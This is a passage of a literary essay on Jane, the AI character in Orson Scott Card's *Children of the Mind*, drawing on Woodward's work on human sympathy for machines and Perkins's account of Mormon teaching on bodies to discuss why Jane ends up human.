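Woodward thinks ordinary people do much the same. She cites Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who found that people are polite to computers and like a computer better when it gives praise. She also retells a story about Jim Lynch, an engineer who worked on a robotic doll. When the doll began crying for its bottle in his office, he hurried around the building to find one, although he could have switched the doll off.

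Woodward tells these stories warmly, as signs of a more sympathetic future, but they also give some support to Qing-jao's view. If an engineer will run for a bottle to comfort a doll whose electronics he designed, Wang-mu's tears for Jane are weak evidence that Jane has a mind. Jane's sacrifice for Path is better evidence.

### A soul and a body

Jane ends the series with a soul, a woman's body and a husband. To readers who see her as a picture of AI, this can look like a retreat from the problem the earlier novel raised, that people have to decide whether to trust a vast mind they cannot control. *Children of the Mind* makes her easier to accept by making her more human.

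Card's religion helps explain why the story goes this way. He is a practising member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and Kristin Perkins, in *Soulful Theatre* (2021), describes how the church's teaching about bodies runs through stage versions of his stories. In Mormon scripture the soul is the spirit and the body together. The founder, Joseph Smith, taught that "the great principle of happiness consists in having a body". The church teaches that people exist as spirits before birth, choose to come to Earth to gain a body, and live on after death in a perfected one. Perkins notes that the scholar Michael Collings finds this pattern in *Speaker for the Dead*.

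Perkins does not write about Jane, but one of the plays is close to her story. In "A Sepulchre of Songs" a girl who has lost her arms and legs appears to trade places with Anansa, the mind of a starship. Perkins connects Anansa's choice of a human body, even a badly injured one, with the Mormon belief that spirits chose to be born. Jane is also a mind that moves starships and ends up in a young woman's body, and her aiúa comes from a realm outside the universe, much as a spirit comes from a life before birth. The match isn't exact, because the Hive Queens called Jane into existence for their own purposes and she chose only her later life.

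Perkins also criticises the idea that a perfected body must have no disabilities. The same criticism applies to Miro, whose damaged body crumbles away as soon as he has a healthy one. "A Sepulchre of Songs" is more generous in this respect, because the girl finds freedom as a ship.

Card has said that his theology and church membership "have no place" in his work, although he accepts that his faith affects it and doesn't object to scholars looking for its influence. The parallels suggest that he would see a body as completing a person, though they don't prove that he set out to write a Mormon parable about a computer. A reader interested in machine minds may instead see Jane as giving up what made her unusual when she gains a body.

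Woodward offers a defence of the body that doesn't depend on religion. She cites researchers who thought that a truly intelligent machine would need emotions, and others who thought that it would need a body to have them. She also quotes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who disagreed and held that a computer could not be programmed to have an emotion, because emotions come from biological evolution. At the end of her chapter, Woodward discusses Sarah Zettel's novel *Fool's War*, in which an AI named Dobbs learns to take human form. She argues that such a being learns sympathy through having a body.

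Jane spares Path while she still lives in the ansible network, long before she has a body that can feel pain. If sympathy has to be learned in a body, her decision is hard to explain, unless she learned it from Ender's body.
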